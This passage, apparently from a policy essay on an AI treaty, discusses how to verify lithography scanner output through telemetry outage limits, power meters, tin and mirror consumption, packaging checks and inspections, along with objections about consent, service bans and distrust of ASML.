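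Counting hours of missing records, not hours without a signal, would solve much of this. A ten-day cable fault would not count against the allowance if the recorder later supplied the records for every hour. The limit could then be far lower, perhaps 0.1%, or less than nine hours per scanner per year. Each scanner should have its own limit. If a site with 16 scanners could pool their 2% allowances, it could withhold one scanner's records for almost 117 days.

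A limit on the length of each outage should be paired with a limit on total outage time, because a cheater could keep reconnecting after 71 hours to avoid the 72-hour alarm. If the total were limited to 175 hours in any 12 months, that cheater would exceed it during the third outage. In the example, an honestly run scanner would almost never reach 175 hours without first having one outage long enough to set off the 72-hour alarm. In practice, though, a bad cable can keep failing until someone replaces it, so the first response to repeated gaps should be an order to repair the connection by a fixed date.

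The verifier should also look for patterns in the gaps, such as gaps that begin shortly before scheduled inspections or keep affecting the same few machines. When a whole site stops sending data, the verifier can investigate it as one event but should still count the lost hours against every scanner. Otherwise, a cheater would have a reason to disconnect the entire site.

Unexplained hours offline could also count as full production against the fab's quota. The draft treaty has a similar rule for broken AI chips, which count as working until officials certify their destruction. At 200 exposures an hour, three unexplained days would use up 14,400 exposures of the fab's quota. The verifier would not have to prove that anyone cut the link on purpose. The penalty works best for a fab producing close to its limit. It would have little effect on a fab with plenty of unused quota, though such a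 fab would also have less reason to hide anything.

### Evidence that does not use the link

A power meter could help show whether a scanner that had stopped reporting was still running. Harack and colleagues note that very detailed power readings, taken 1,000 times a second, can reveal information about what an AI chip is computing, whereas aggregated readings can't reveal the same information. An hourly average for one scanner should likewise not reveal its recipes. It would probably show whether the scanner was off, but idling might look much like printing, because pumps and cooling run in both cases.

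A meter for the whole fab would be much less useful. If a scanner drew 1 megawatt in a fab that used 100, switching it on would change the total by 1%, which ordinary variation could hide. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests electricity monitoring and satellite imagery to confirm that an entire fab has shut down, which is a much larger change.

Evidence of secret production builds up slowly in a scanner's parts and consumables. An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, 50,000 of them a second, according to Silicon Canals. The tin gradually contaminates the mirror that collects the light, so the mirror is replaced yearly. Three days of secret printing would use up less than 1% of the mirror's life, so mirror replacements could expose months of secret printing but not a few days. Those three days would also use about 13 billion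 droplets, so weighing the tin at each inspection might be more sensitive, provided the fab had no hidden supply. Immersion scanners don't use tin, so inspectors would have to track other supplies, such as laser gas.

Hidden wafers also have to be made into finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. If those plants handled more chips than the scanners' records could account for, the verifier would have evidence of hidden production even without telemetry. That evidence would come months late, and a country with its own memory and packaging plants could avoid the check.

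Searching vehicles at the gate is less promising. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but one person can carry a box of 25 wafers.

### Four objections

States may refuse the duty to connect. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement to halt superintelligence can work without worldwide adoption, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could deter and detect violations elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for EUV scanners, since ASML is the only maker and could require a heartbeat as a condition of sale. *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (van Gerven, 2026) describes a proposal by two campaigners, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, to sell the most advanced scanners only to organisations that meet standards on the rule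 of law and safe AI. Van Gerven thinks only international agreements can place meaningful limits on AI. Conditions of sale would do little about the immersion scanners already in China and nothing about Chinese-made ones, so the duty to connect those machines depends on China's consent.

A service ban might make the link illegal even if China consented. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, recommends restricting ASML's servicing of immersion scanners already in Chinese fabs. A separate device avoids much of this problem, because the verifier could install and repair it without servicing the scanner. A power meter needs no help from ASML. A device that reads the scanner's internal wafer counter probably does, so governments would still need to exempt it from the ban. The legal problem is solvable, but a country facing a service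 ban may see little reason to accept monitoring unless the two are negotiated together.

Both sides might also distrust the maker as an intermediary. US officials did not accept ASML's account of the suspected EUV scanner in China. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) noted in late July that no evidence for the suspicion was public. Chinese fabs also have reasons to distrust ASML, including the allegation that it offered to inform on them. For data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest that each side supply its own recording device, and a neutral party may add a third. The devices record the same traffic, and a mismatch alerts everyone.

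Duplicate recorders would protect a scanner's data after it left the machine, but would not help if the machine produced false data. If ASML's software reported 100 wafers when the scanner had exposed 200, all three devices would record 100. At least one sensor should therefore work independently of the scanner's software. A sensor that counted wafers as they entered and left the scanner, for example, would largely solve this problem.

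Frequent inspections could expose the secrets that fabs isolated their machines to protect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that inspecting chipmaking machines directly might disrupt production and raise stronger security concerns than inspecting chips. Fabs could cover neighbouring equipment, blank the screens and limit inspectors to the seals, the serial number and the counter. They could also ask for inspectors from countries without a competing chip industry. These precautions seem adequate for two or three visits a year across all 314 scanners. They would be much harder to sustain at 35 visits a year, and a fab that had to stop work for every broken cable would have good reason to want to isolate its machines again.
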